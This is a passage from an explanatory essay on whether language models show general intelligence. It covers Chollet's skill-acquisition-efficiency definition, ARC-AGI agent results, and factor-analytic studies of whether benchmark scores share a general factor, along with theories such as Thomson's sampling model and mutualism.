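The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained Llama 3, its 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times what the child hears. Because a 13-year-old already speaks fluently and can follow an argument, the child is by far the more efficient learner on language alone.

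The ratio exaggerates the difference in some ways. Children also learn by seeing, touching and talking to people who respond to them, which a word count leaves out. Llama 3 was trained on computer code, legal documents and dozens of languages, so the two were not learning the same thing. BabyLM's results suggest that learning grammar takes much less text than developers use. The winning networks in 2023 learned from at most 100 million words and scored higher on the competition's own language tests than models trained on trillions. But those networks could not have written software or answered questions about law, and much of a large model's additional training text presumably provides that breadth.

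Chollet thought evolution could not have given children much detailed knowledge, although some people would count it as millions of years of pretraining that add to a child's own experience. Natural selection passes information into the genes very slowly, and only information about features of the world that stay the same for a long time, so children don't inherit knowledge such as the rules of English spelling. Most of the knowledge that evolution did supply is core knowledge that we share with other primates.

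In their *Nature* article, Chen and colleagues accept that language models learn slowly but deny that this matters, because a slow learner may end up as able as a fast one. This is surely right about ability. If one surgeon needed twice as much training as another but both now operate equally well, a patient has no reason to prefer the one who learned faster.

The patient might have a reason if something unexpected happened during the operation. LeCun argued in 2026 that intelligence shows in situations one has not been prepared for, which is an old idea in the field. Chollet quotes a paraphrase of John McCarthy, a founder of AI, that describes the aim as making machines do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for ...". A slow learner with a vast education can do well as long as that education covers the tasks that come up. On this view, the reply in *Nature* shows that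 the models are skilled, which Chollet would not deny.

But Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games faster than most people, even though it had not seen them before. This doesn't fit the view that it learns slowly and relies on what it learned in training. Its training was enormously inefficient, but the trained model learns certain new things quickly. Whether Astra counts as an efficient learner depends on whether we assess the trained model alone or include its training.

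### Is the learner the training process or the trained model?

In Chollet's scheme, an intelligent system takes in experience and produces a "skill program", which then performs the task. For neural networks, he treats the training algorithm as the intelligent system and the trained network as a skill program, a "non-intelligent output artifact". The intelligent system takes no part in the final test.

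By Chollet's measure, GPT-6.2 has plenty of skill but no intelligence, whatever it scores. Only the process that trained it could count as intelligent, and that process does badly on the measure because it needs trillions of words. Some of the credit for its successes would also belong to the engineers who chose the data.

This was a natural way to describe the networks of 2019, most of which did one thing and learned nothing after training. It is awkward for a model that learns from its prompt. Chollet's second example of an intelligent system is a program that looks at an ARC puzzle and writes another program to solve it. The best systems now work this way. When the testers gave Astra a place to run code, it wrote a navigation program for a maze game, then a program for fighting and one that predicted the movements of patrolling guards. It also wrote a tool to check its predictions against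 what it saw. By Chollet's definitions, these files are the skill programs, and the model together with its workspace is the intelligent system.

The same is true of much smaller systems. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built on an open Chinese model that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using a single graphics card and no internet access. Each agent tries a few actions to test a guess about the rules, then records in a file which rules it has confirmed or rejected. Nobody trained the model's weights on the test games, and everything an agent learned about a game was in its prompt and files.

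If the trained model is the learner, its pretraining counts as "priors" instead of "experience". Only the part relevant to the task still counts against the model. Chollet designed the measure so that knowing Roman history barely lowers a system's score for learning a maze game. General knowledge about mazes, keys, guards and how to program a search would lower it more, and a language model has read about all of these. No one can say whether the denominator is large or small.

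Chollet held that a test based on core knowledge should not be used on AI systems with more extensive priors. Strictly applied, this rule would disqualify every language model from ARC-AGI. But it is hard to apply evenly, because the adults who set the human baseline also had decades of experience, and many had presumably played video games. The test counts only their actions, not that experience. If we treat Astra the same way, it learned these games more efficiently than they did.

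Developers who want a high ARC-AGI score can train a model on thousands of imitation puzzles, and keeping the real test puzzles private doesn't prevent this. Mithil Vakde, an independent researcher, therefore considers the tests unsolved as measures of learning from little data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports training a small transformer from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, with the answers to the test puzzles hidden. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card, and the model scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a larger network, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard in 2026. Pretrained models score far higher than both, so much of their advantage must come from what they had already learned.

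We can also define the learner too narrowly. GPT-5.6 Sol alone scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Without changing its weights, Zeng and colleagues added software that made it write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan moves. The score rose to 95.35%. Some of the gain came from replaying low-scoring games and keeping the better result, but that can hardly explain most of it. The model could evidently do the reasoning the games required, but it needed outside help to organize the work. Part of the credit therefore belongs to the method, as it would if a person could solve a problem only when told to write everything down.

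The training process is a poor learner by human standards, at least for language, but the trained model is a very good one within the limits of these games when it can keep notes. The trained model's learning ability seems more useful for judging the myth claim, because people use that model, call it general, and will give it the next unfamiliar task. The efficiency of training matters to anyone who wants to know how hard it will be to teach models something for which little data exists.

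### Breadth or efficiency?

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) argues that on Chollet's definition a more intelligent system is also more general, since it can apply its intelligence to acquiring a wider range of skills. That would remove the need to choose between breadth and efficiency. But Vakde's transformer is a counterexample, because it learned efficiently in one area and not in others. It learned a lot from 1,000 puzzles and 67 cents' worth of computing, but it could not learn to summarize a letter.

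Chollet's formula avoids this problem because the evaluator first sets the scope, meaning the tasks that count. If the scope is everything people can learn, Vakde's network scores zero on nearly all of it, and its average is tiny. If the scope is only grid puzzles, the same network may do very well. Breadth therefore enters the formula through the choice of tasks, while efficiency determines how much each task adds, so efficiency alone can't show whether a system is general.

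Breadth alone is also an incomplete measure of intelligence. A program with a hand-built routine for every job that existed in 2020 would be very broad, but most people would hesitate to call it intelligent, because it would be useless for any job invented since.

Ordinary usage, however, seems to put more weight on breadth. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, and nobody concluded that he had lost his general intelligence along with his ability to learn new facts. We also describe some people as slow learners who eventually succeeded. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) has it about right, doubting that our sprawling idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but finding it hard to deny that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence.

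If intelligence is only efficiency at acquiring skills, a system that already knew how to do everything would have zero intelligence. It would have nothing left to learn, so its generalization difficulty would be zero on every task. This is an odd result, but Chollet accepts it because he regards what such a system has as skill.

With his 2019 definition, Chollet no longer needed the claim that general intelligence is a myth. The definition treats general intelligence as a matter of degree over a chosen scope, so the dispute becomes how wide a range of tasks a given system can learn quickly. At present, that range extends to small games with fixed rules. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of the application of known ones.

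## The general factor: whether benchmark scores rise and fall together

Chollet's measure assesses one learner at a time, whereas psychologists' main evidence for general intelligence comes from comparing many people. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that scores on very different mental tests correlate positively, so people who do better than average on one test tend to do better on the others. This pattern is called the positive manifold. If mental skills were unrelated, a person's vocabulary would not predict their arithmetic. Spearman proposed that a single underlying variable, general intelligence or "g", accounts for the pattern.

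Researchers have run hundreds of language models on the same benchmarks, so they can now look for this pattern with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests.

### How a general factor comes out of test scores

Suppose three tests all correlate with each other at 0.7, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the scores rise and fall in perfect step. An analyst can look for a common dimension as follows:

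1. Rescale each test so that its scores have a variance, or spread, of 1. The three tests then have a total variance of 3.
2. Add the three scores together, using the weights that make the sum vary as much as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise bigger weights would always give a bigger spread. The three tests are interchangeable here, so each gets a weight of 1/√3.
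3. Calculate the variance of the sum, which is (3 + 6 × 0.7) ÷ 3 = 2.4. The 3 comes from the tests themselves, and the 6 from the three pairs of tests, each counted twice.

This sum is the first principal component. It accounts for 2.4 of the total variance of 3, or 80%. Two further components of 0.3 each account for the rest, such as whether someone is better at the first test or the second. If the tests were uncorrelated, all three components would have a size of 1.

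Factor analysis, a related method, separates what the tests share from what is specific to each, including random error. For the same three tests, it gives one factor that accounts for 70% of the total variance and all of the shared variance. Each test's correlation with the factor, called its loading, is √0.7, or about 0.84. The same data can therefore give 80%, 70% or 100%, depending on the statistic, so percentages from different studies are only roughly comparable. Psychologists usually put the general factor's share in human test batteries at 40 to 60%.

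A general factor describes differences within a group and does not show how able or versatile any member is. If a hundred Go programs of varying strength were tested on twelve board sizes, the stronger programs would do better on most sizes. A large general factor would therefore appear, even though the programs could only play Go. A hundred identical copies of a perfect generalist would show no general factor, because their scores would not differ. A general factor therefore can't by itself refute the claim that general intelligence is a myth. But if it appears across tests that have little in common, it is evidence against the idea that a model's skills are unrelated.

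### Studies that find one dominant factor

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, collected scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. After removing near-duplicates, they compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and subject knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in scores. Ilić and Gignac had also expected four narrower factors, one for each kind of test, but found only one, which combined reading and knowledge.

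That general factor is stronger than the one in people, whose test scores correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. Nine of the twelve came from MMLU, and none measured spatial ability. Some were also very long, which reduces the chance errors that weaken correlations. Ilić and Gignac considered the narrow range of tests and their length separately, and thought neither was enough to explain the difference. The verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the models, and the models' scores on the six shortest tests still correlated at 0.63 on average. But the gap is small if we compare that 0.63 with the human verbal tests.

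The same pattern appears in newer models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. It contained 421 usable configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, and 12 benchmarks ranging from graduate-level science questions to simulated banking work. Zhu's main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance.

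Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. They took this partly as a sign that the benchmarks were redundant. They therefore gave ten models adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use to measure particular mental functions:

- Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the player works out the missing cell in a three-by-three grid of patterns.
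- A test of spatial working memory, in which the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes already known to be empty.
- The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player infers a sorting rule from feedback and has to notice when the rule changes without warning.

A model's average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on 11 standard benchmarks, so the general factor seems to extend beyond exam-style questions. But scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices, which psychologists treat as a standard measure of reasoning about new problems, correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. The models generally did better when the puzzles were in text, whereas people found the text versions harder. With so few models, neither correlation is precise, and the 0.09 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.7.

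### Three factors, or eight

Other researchers have divided models' abilities into several factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models from the GPT-3 era on 27 tasks. They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which balances fit to the data against simplicity, and arrived at three: comprehension, reasoning, and predicting the next token of ordinary text. Together they accounted for 82% of the variance. The researchers concluded that the models' capabilities were "not monolithic".

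After pretraining, developers tune models to follow instructions rather than to continue any text, which may explain why next-token prediction is separate. In this sample, tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on next-token prediction.

Even so, these data contain a strong common dimension. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, so a single component must account for at least 57% of the variance, by the same arithmetic as in the three-test example. The factors also correlated with each other. The correlation between comprehension and reasoning, for example, was 0.51. The details are uncertain because 29 models is a small sample for 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly. A second analysis, using a Bayesian method better suited to small samples, produced similar groups of tasks.

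Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, which they gave names such as long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. Some factors were much weaker than others. No task had a loading above 0.38 on the factor for social and ethical judgment, so that factor accounts for at most 14% of the variance in any task. All eight reappeared when the researchers left out a random 30% of the models, which suggests that a few unusual models didn't produce them. But the researchers did not claim that eight was the only correct number.

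### Why the counts differ

| Study | Models | Tests | Method of choosing the number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then checks of fit | One general factor and one narrower factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | One factor |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | One factor |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | Three correlated factors |
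| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and an 85% threshold | Eight uncorrelated factors |

Much of the disagreement comes from the methods. Kaiser's rule keeps every component that accounts for more variance than a single test does. But chance correlations also produce such components, and random scores for 60 models on 44 tests would usually yield more than a dozen. Maimon and colleagues also required the factors to account for 85% of the variance, which is hard to reach with only a few factors if one is large and the rest are small.

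To allow for chance, parallel analysis compares the real data with many sets of random scores of the same size. It keeps a factor only if it is larger than the corresponding factor in 95% of the random sets. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses this method because Kaiser's rule tends to keep too many factors. In Zhu's data, the first component had a size of 9.53, above the random threshold of 1.79. The second had a size of 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so the analysis kept only the first. The Bayesian information criterion, another common method, gave four factors on the same scores.

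Maimon and colleagues also assumed that their factors were uncorrelated. Analysts usually rotate factors, which means redefining them so that each is closely tied to a few tests and easy to name. As Zhu explains, if the rotated factors must stay uncorrelated, the variance that all the tests share is spread among them. A general factor can then disappear from the results even though the tests correlate strongly.

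Whether scores rise and fall together also depends on the choice of tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found an average correlation of only 0.10 between scores on eight safety benchmarks, and different criteria for choosing the number of factors favored two or three. Within a group of benchmarks about refusals, the average correlation was 0.78 after one benchmark was scored in reverse. Evidently, a readiness to refuse requests can raise a model's score on one safety test and lower it on another. These tests measure how a model behaves as much as what it can do, so they are weak evidence against a general ability, but they do show that testing language models doesn't always produce a positive manifold.

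*ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results partly to tests that cover the range of abilities poorly. Psychologists took decades to assemble tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, and AI may need a different set. A collection of mostly exam questions will favor a single factor, while one with several tests of some narrow skill may produce a factor for that skill.

### A general factor and narrower ones

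In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) directly compared six possible structures instead of letting a rule determine the number of factors. They used more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and two kinds of reasoning. They measured how badly each structure fitted the correlations between questions and how well it predicted answers they had held back. On the second measure, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

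| Structure | Misfit (lower is better) | Prediction (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor and nothing else | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor that acts through the benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Benchmark factors that correlate with each other | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
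| A general factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues preferred a model that combines a general factor with unrelated benchmark factors. The benchmark factors alone predicted answers as well as the combined model but could not explain why scores on different benchmarks correlate. The general factor alone explained most of those correlations but predicted answers less well. The results don't clearly favor the combined model over one in which the general factor acts through the benchmark factors, since the two fit equally well and have nearly the same prediction score. Both models include a general factor and narrower factors.

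The narrower factors may not match the names of the benchmarks. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures could still fit well. All six structures also underestimated how strongly performance on questions from different benchmarks correlates. People assemble benchmarks for convenience, so there is no reason to expect each one to measure a distinct ability.

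The general factor was also a poor guide to which models were the very best. Hardy and colleagues ranked models by their estimated general factor, after adjusting for differences such as who had submitted each model. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed there in the new ranking, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

### Older and newer models

A general factor can appear because a sample contains both very weak and very strong models. Suppose researchers gave a dozen tests to children aged 5 to 15. The older children would do better on nearly all of them, so their scores would correlate strongly across the whole group even if scores were uncorrelated among children of the same age. The same can happen with language models released years apart.

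Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings of models. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If each field needed its own unrelated skill, the correlation between categories should be much lower. But Epoch AI warns that the range of release dates affects these correlations. One of its benchmarks has scores for models from 2019 to 2025, and models released so far apart would rank in much the same order on almost any test.

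Zhu tried to remove this effect by predicting each benchmark score from the model's release date and analyzing only the remaining differences. The first factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this change is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a small rise to a fall of about 33 percentage points. When Zhu used only one configuration of each model, the share fell by 24 points from about 90%.

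Release date may therefore account for a good part of the general factor, but apparently not all of it, since parallel analysis still kept exactly one factor after the adjustment for release date. The adjustment also removes real progress, because newer models are better partly because their developers have improved them in many fields at once. After the adjustment, models that are good for their date in one field still tend to be good for their date in others.

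### One number for each model

Researchers broadly agree that scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding rise and fall together across a wide range of models, and that one dimension accounts for at least half the variance. They disagree about how much the remaining variance matters.

The Epoch Capabilities Index ignores it deliberately. It combines 41 benchmarks into a single score for each model, which Epoch AI compares to the result of an IQ test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that each model has one number for its capability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The expected score then follows an S-shaped curve:

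score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points more capable should score 73%, and one 20 points more capable should score 88%. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. This makes it possible to compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' results link those benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set it by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

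The index assumes a single capability, so its giving every model one number is no evidence that such a capability exists. Its success in reproducing the actual scores is better evidence. Ho and colleagues themselves call the assumption over-simplified, and Epoch AI notes that a highly specialized model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model can have, for example, a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155.

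Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at what the single number misses. In a principal component analysis of the data behind the index, the first component accounted for about half the variance, less than in Zhu's study. This may be because the benchmarks were more varied and included tests of vision, computer use and games. Many scores were also missing and had to be estimated. The second component was only about as large as random data might produce. Models ranked high on it if they were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. This fits Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents, so the component may be real despite its small size.

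Another way to judge the smaller factors is to see whether they improve predictions. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid work, a model's average on the others accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, while three factors accounted for 81%. The gain is modest, but it also appeared for seven of the eight other benchmarks. Linear methods predicted better with several factors, but methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, predicted better with the average.

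Zhu found that parallel analysis keeps one factor, but that three factors predict better. These findings are compatible because a factor can be too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 96 and still contain some useful information. The extra information was not specific to paid work, since the four work benchmarks did not form their own factor under the rule Zhu had chosen in advance.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, made similar predictions with a much larger set of tests. They ran 65 models on more than 100,000 questions from 163 tasks. Their method assumes that each model has a general ability, which affects its answer to every question, and several narrower abilities, which matter more for some questions than others. Given a new model's answers to just 16 well-chosen questions, and other models'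 results on 112 other tasks, the method predicted the new model's scores on those tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. A version with only one ability predicted less accurately.

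## What could cause a general factor in language models

Krumdick and colleagues predicted scores well by assuming that every model has a general ability, but the assumption could be useful even if no such ability exists. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates two things that psychologists call g. Psychometric g is the pattern in the scores, usually the first principal component, while psychological g is a real capacity in each person that produces the pattern. Psychologists have little doubt that the pattern exists, but they have argued since Spearman about whether the capacity does. The claim that general intelligence is a myth is about the capacity, so Kelly could accept every correlation between benchmarks and still deny that general intelligence causes them.

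### One ability, or an index of many

Spearman thought that people differ in a kind of mental energy that every task uses. Later psychologists instead proposed brain size, working memory or how fast the brain processes information. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) point out that a century of research has brought no agreement on any of these. They also describe two ways in which one number can summarize many. If several thermometers rise and fall together, their common factor is temperature, which causes all the readings. An economic index summarizes the performance of many companies but doesn't cause it.

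Factor analysis can't distinguish between these two cases. The essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) gives the example of ten measurements of different cars, including price, weight, width and horsepower. The leading factor rises with all of them except gas mileage and roughly describes a car's size. Size is a sensible summary of the measurements, but it isn't a component of the car.

The essay also stresses that a general factor follows algebraically from the correlations. Whenever all the tests correlate positively with one another, the leading factor must correlate positively with every test. The essay reports a thousand simulations of five imaginary tests with random positive correlations, in which a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average. This doesn't disprove psychological g, as the essay acknowledges. But finding a factor adds little to finding the correlations,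 so an explanation has to start with why the scores correlate.

### Thomson's independent elements

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that tests can correlate even if people have no general ability. In Thomson's model, a mind consists of a huge number of small elements, called "bonds", and being strong in one has no connection with being strong in another. Each test draws on many elements, and any two tests have some in common. Suppose there are ten tests and a pool of 1,000 elements:

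1. Each person has a random strength in each element, independent of all the others, with a variance of 1.
2. Each test draws half of the pool at random, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 500 elements. The scores on each test therefore have a variance of 500.
3. Any two tests share about 250 elements. Only these make the two sets of scores vary together, so the correlation is about 250 ÷ 500, or 0.5.
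4. By the same arithmetic as in the three-test example, the first principal component has a variance of (10 + 90 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 5.5, out of a total of 10.

The first component accounts for 55% of the variance, and the other nine account for about 5% each. An analyst who saw only the scores would report a strong general factor, within the range that psychologists find in people, and no sign of a second one. But these imaginary people have only 1,000 unrelated abilities, and two people with the same total score could be strong in completely different ones.

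Tredoux (2025) gives the general formula in *A Gaggle of g's*. If one test draws on a share *p*₁ of the pool and another draws on a share *p*₂, their expected correlation is √(*p*₁*p*₂), so shares of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6. To produce the average correlation of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found among language models, each test would have to draw on nearly three-quarters of the pool.

Tredoux thinks that Thomson merely divided general ability into parts, because any element can contribute to any test. The example above gives this some support, since the average element helps with five of the ten tests and is therefore much less specialized than a squirrel's memory for acorns. Tredoux adds that a hard problem often requires several steps in the right order. A mind can't solve it just by applying more elements, and Thomson never explained what would organize them.

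But the two theories still describe the mind differently. If people differ in one general ability, raising it improves performance on every test. In Thomson's model, strengthening one element improves only the tests that use it, and only slightly.

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, by van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, summarizes other objections from psychologists who believed in a real g. Some very narrow tests are good measures of the general factor, even though they should draw on few elements. Repeating a list of digits forward seems closely related to repeating it backward, yet scores on the two tasks correlate only modestly. Brain damage can also destroy one skill and spare the rest, whereas losing widely shared elements should do general harm. In their 2017 paper, van der Maas and colleagues were unsure how solid these findings are. Researchers could test the brain-damage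 objection more cleanly in language models by deleting parts of a network, as Olsson and colleagues did with induction heads, and measuring which skills suffer.

Correlations alone can't show whether Thomson's or Spearman's model is right. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) reports that the two are statistically indistinguishable, even though they imply very different things about the brain. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) tentatively suggests looking at the geometry of the scores instead. If a few factors determine performance on many tests, the scores, apart from random noise, must lie on a flat surface with few dimensions, whereas thousands of independent elements would not limit the scores in this way.

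### Abilities that help each other

Scores can also correlate when each test measures a separate ability, if the abilities help each other develop. In 2006 van der Maas and colleagues compared this to a group of lakes. Lakes with better water might also have more kinds of plants and animals. Biologists would not need a "lake factor" to explain the correlation, because each part of an ecosystem can help the others thrive. Children's abilities may develop similarly. A better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies make that memory more efficient. Language and reasoning also seem to help each other.

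The researchers call this mutualism and describe it with equations that biologists use for populations of animals. Each ability grows quickly at first and then levels off. Once growth has stopped, the equation for ability *i* reduces to

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ, summed over all the other abilities *j*

- xᵢ is the final level of the ability.
- Kᵢ is the level that it would reach without help, which differs from person to person.
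- Mᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*.

In one simulation, the researchers gave 1,000 imaginary people 16 abilities each. The unaided levels averaged 3 and were unrelated to each other, and every M was 0.05. Each ability was helped by the other 15, so its average final level satisfied x = 3 + 15 × 0.05 × x, which gives 12. Scores on the 16 abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. The correlations disappeared when the researchers set every M to zero. When they left M at zero but made the unaided levels correlate, as would happen if people differed in a real g, the results looked almost the same as the original ones.

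The abilities can help each other only weakly, and some can even hinder others, without changing the result much. If abilities help each other more within certain groups than between them, narrower factors appear alongside the general one, much as in the language-model data that Hardy and colleagues analyzed. Gignac objects that mutualism takes time, so correlations should be lower in small children, but the general factor seems to be stable from the age of three. Van der Maas and a colleague have published a rebuttal.

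Learning one ability during pretraining might help a language model learn others. For example, a model that has learned to follow arguments in legal text may need fewer examples to learn to follow them in philosophy. Such a model would have no single general ability, but its abilities would improve one another, unlike the tools in a Swiss Army knife.

### Bigger and newer models

These theories come from the study of people. Language models' scores may also correlate for reasons other than their wide range of release dates. As Krakauer points out, different companies train their models on overlapping internet text and try to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

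Another problem is that many entries on public leaderboards are variants of one base model. If developers make fifty versions of a strong model, all fifty will probably do well on most tests, but they will provide far less independent evidence than fifty unrelated models would. Ilić and Gignac discarded most of their models for this reason, but the larger samples gave very similar results, so variants probably don't explain their general factor.

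Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined the effect of a model's size, meaning its number of weights. The data were the scores of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 tasks, ranging from counting objects to recognizing sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each task's scores from the models' sizes, using an S-shaped curve that allowed for lucky guesses, and subtracted the predictions from the actual scores. After this adjustment, the average correlation between tasks was 0.48.

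With 19 tasks, an average correlation of 0.48 still means that the first component accounts for at least half the variance. Size therefore explains part of the pattern but leaves much of it unexplained. Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. In Kearns's preferred model, which takes size into account, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

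But that model also used transformed scores, to allow for the S-shaped curve. When Kearns analyzed the transformed scores without size, the three largest factors were almost the same as with size included, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the transformation seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

Even if size explained the whole factor, it would be unclear why. Adding weights might improve some general ability, much as a larger brain might, or it might just give a network room for more separate skills. Kearns makes no claim about causes. Developers also usually train bigger models on more text, which makes the effects of size harder to isolate.

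Krakauer examined time instead of size, using 19 models with scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. After Krakauer subtracted the steady improvement in scores over time, the component still accounted for 77%, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively. Zhu adjusted for release date in a larger sample, which also weakened the general factor but did not remove it.

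Krakauer also analyzed each period separately, using four of the benchmarks.

| Release dates | Models | Variance from the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onward | 4 | 64% |

In Krakauer's interpretation, the general factor was strongest when every company was building bigger versions of the same kind of network, and it weakened as companies began to specialize in models that reason at length or rely on tools. The last row can't support this, because it rests on four models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models on the same four benchmarks, the first component was 64% or more about one time in twenty, and with only four models this would happen more often. Krakauer calls the evidence for a second factor in that period only suggestive. Haznitrama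 and colleagues found a single factor in a much larger sample, which also counts against a split, although they did not adjust for release date.

The two middle rows are more informative. The seven models in the third row came out within about six months of each other, so years of steady progress can't explain why their scores correlate. A dominant factor still appeared, and it was larger than chance would produce.

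Krakauer also claims to have found trade-offs beneath the general factor, which would support Kelly's expectation that improving one kind of thinking makes another worse. After Krakauer removed the first component from the five-benchmark scores, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks correlated negatively, and the average correlation was −0.24. But removing the component produces negative correlations even if there are no trade-offs. All five benchmarks count almost equally toward the component, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. A model that is above zero on some benchmarks must then be below zero on others, and the average correlation has to be close to −0.25.

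### Deep and contingent worlds

Companies may also produce the correlations by working on every skill at once. Epoch AI describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and a developer can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes completely different work. Developers do all of this work because customers want every ability.

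AI has resembled each world at different times. AlphaGo fits the contingent world. A few years later, networks trained only to predict web text were overtaking specialized language programs on many tasks at once, which looked more like the deep world. In a purely contingent world, the general factor would largely reflect how much money and effort each developer had put into its models.

Epoch AI finds what it calls weak evidence for the contingent world in its second component, which has Claude models at one end. The five models at the other end were all from OpenAI. If one ability governed everything, Anthropic's work on coding agents should have made those Claude models exceptional at advanced mathematics too, and it did not. This evidence comes from models released by 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 is very good at mathematics, but people outside Anthropic can't easily tell whether its training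 in coding helped with that or the company also trained it heavily in mathematics.

Developers' spending may be a better clue. They invest heavily in specialized training material, including practice environments for particular industries, and would have less reason to if general training improved everything. But specialized practice might also improve other skills, so this spending doesn't rule out the deep world.

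Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that their developers have not prepared them for, and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. They should in the deep world, but need not in the contingent world. Such a test is hard to choose because outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Tests that the leading models fail also attract more attention than tests they pass, which could bias the choice.

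Haznitrama and colleagues adapted tests from psychology that come fairly close to this proposal, but they tested only ten models and got mixed results, so both possibilities remain open.

Models could keep improving across the board in either world, but in the contingent one, "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for". A model would stay bad at any skill that nobody had paid for, however good it was at everything else.

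### Ability or achievement

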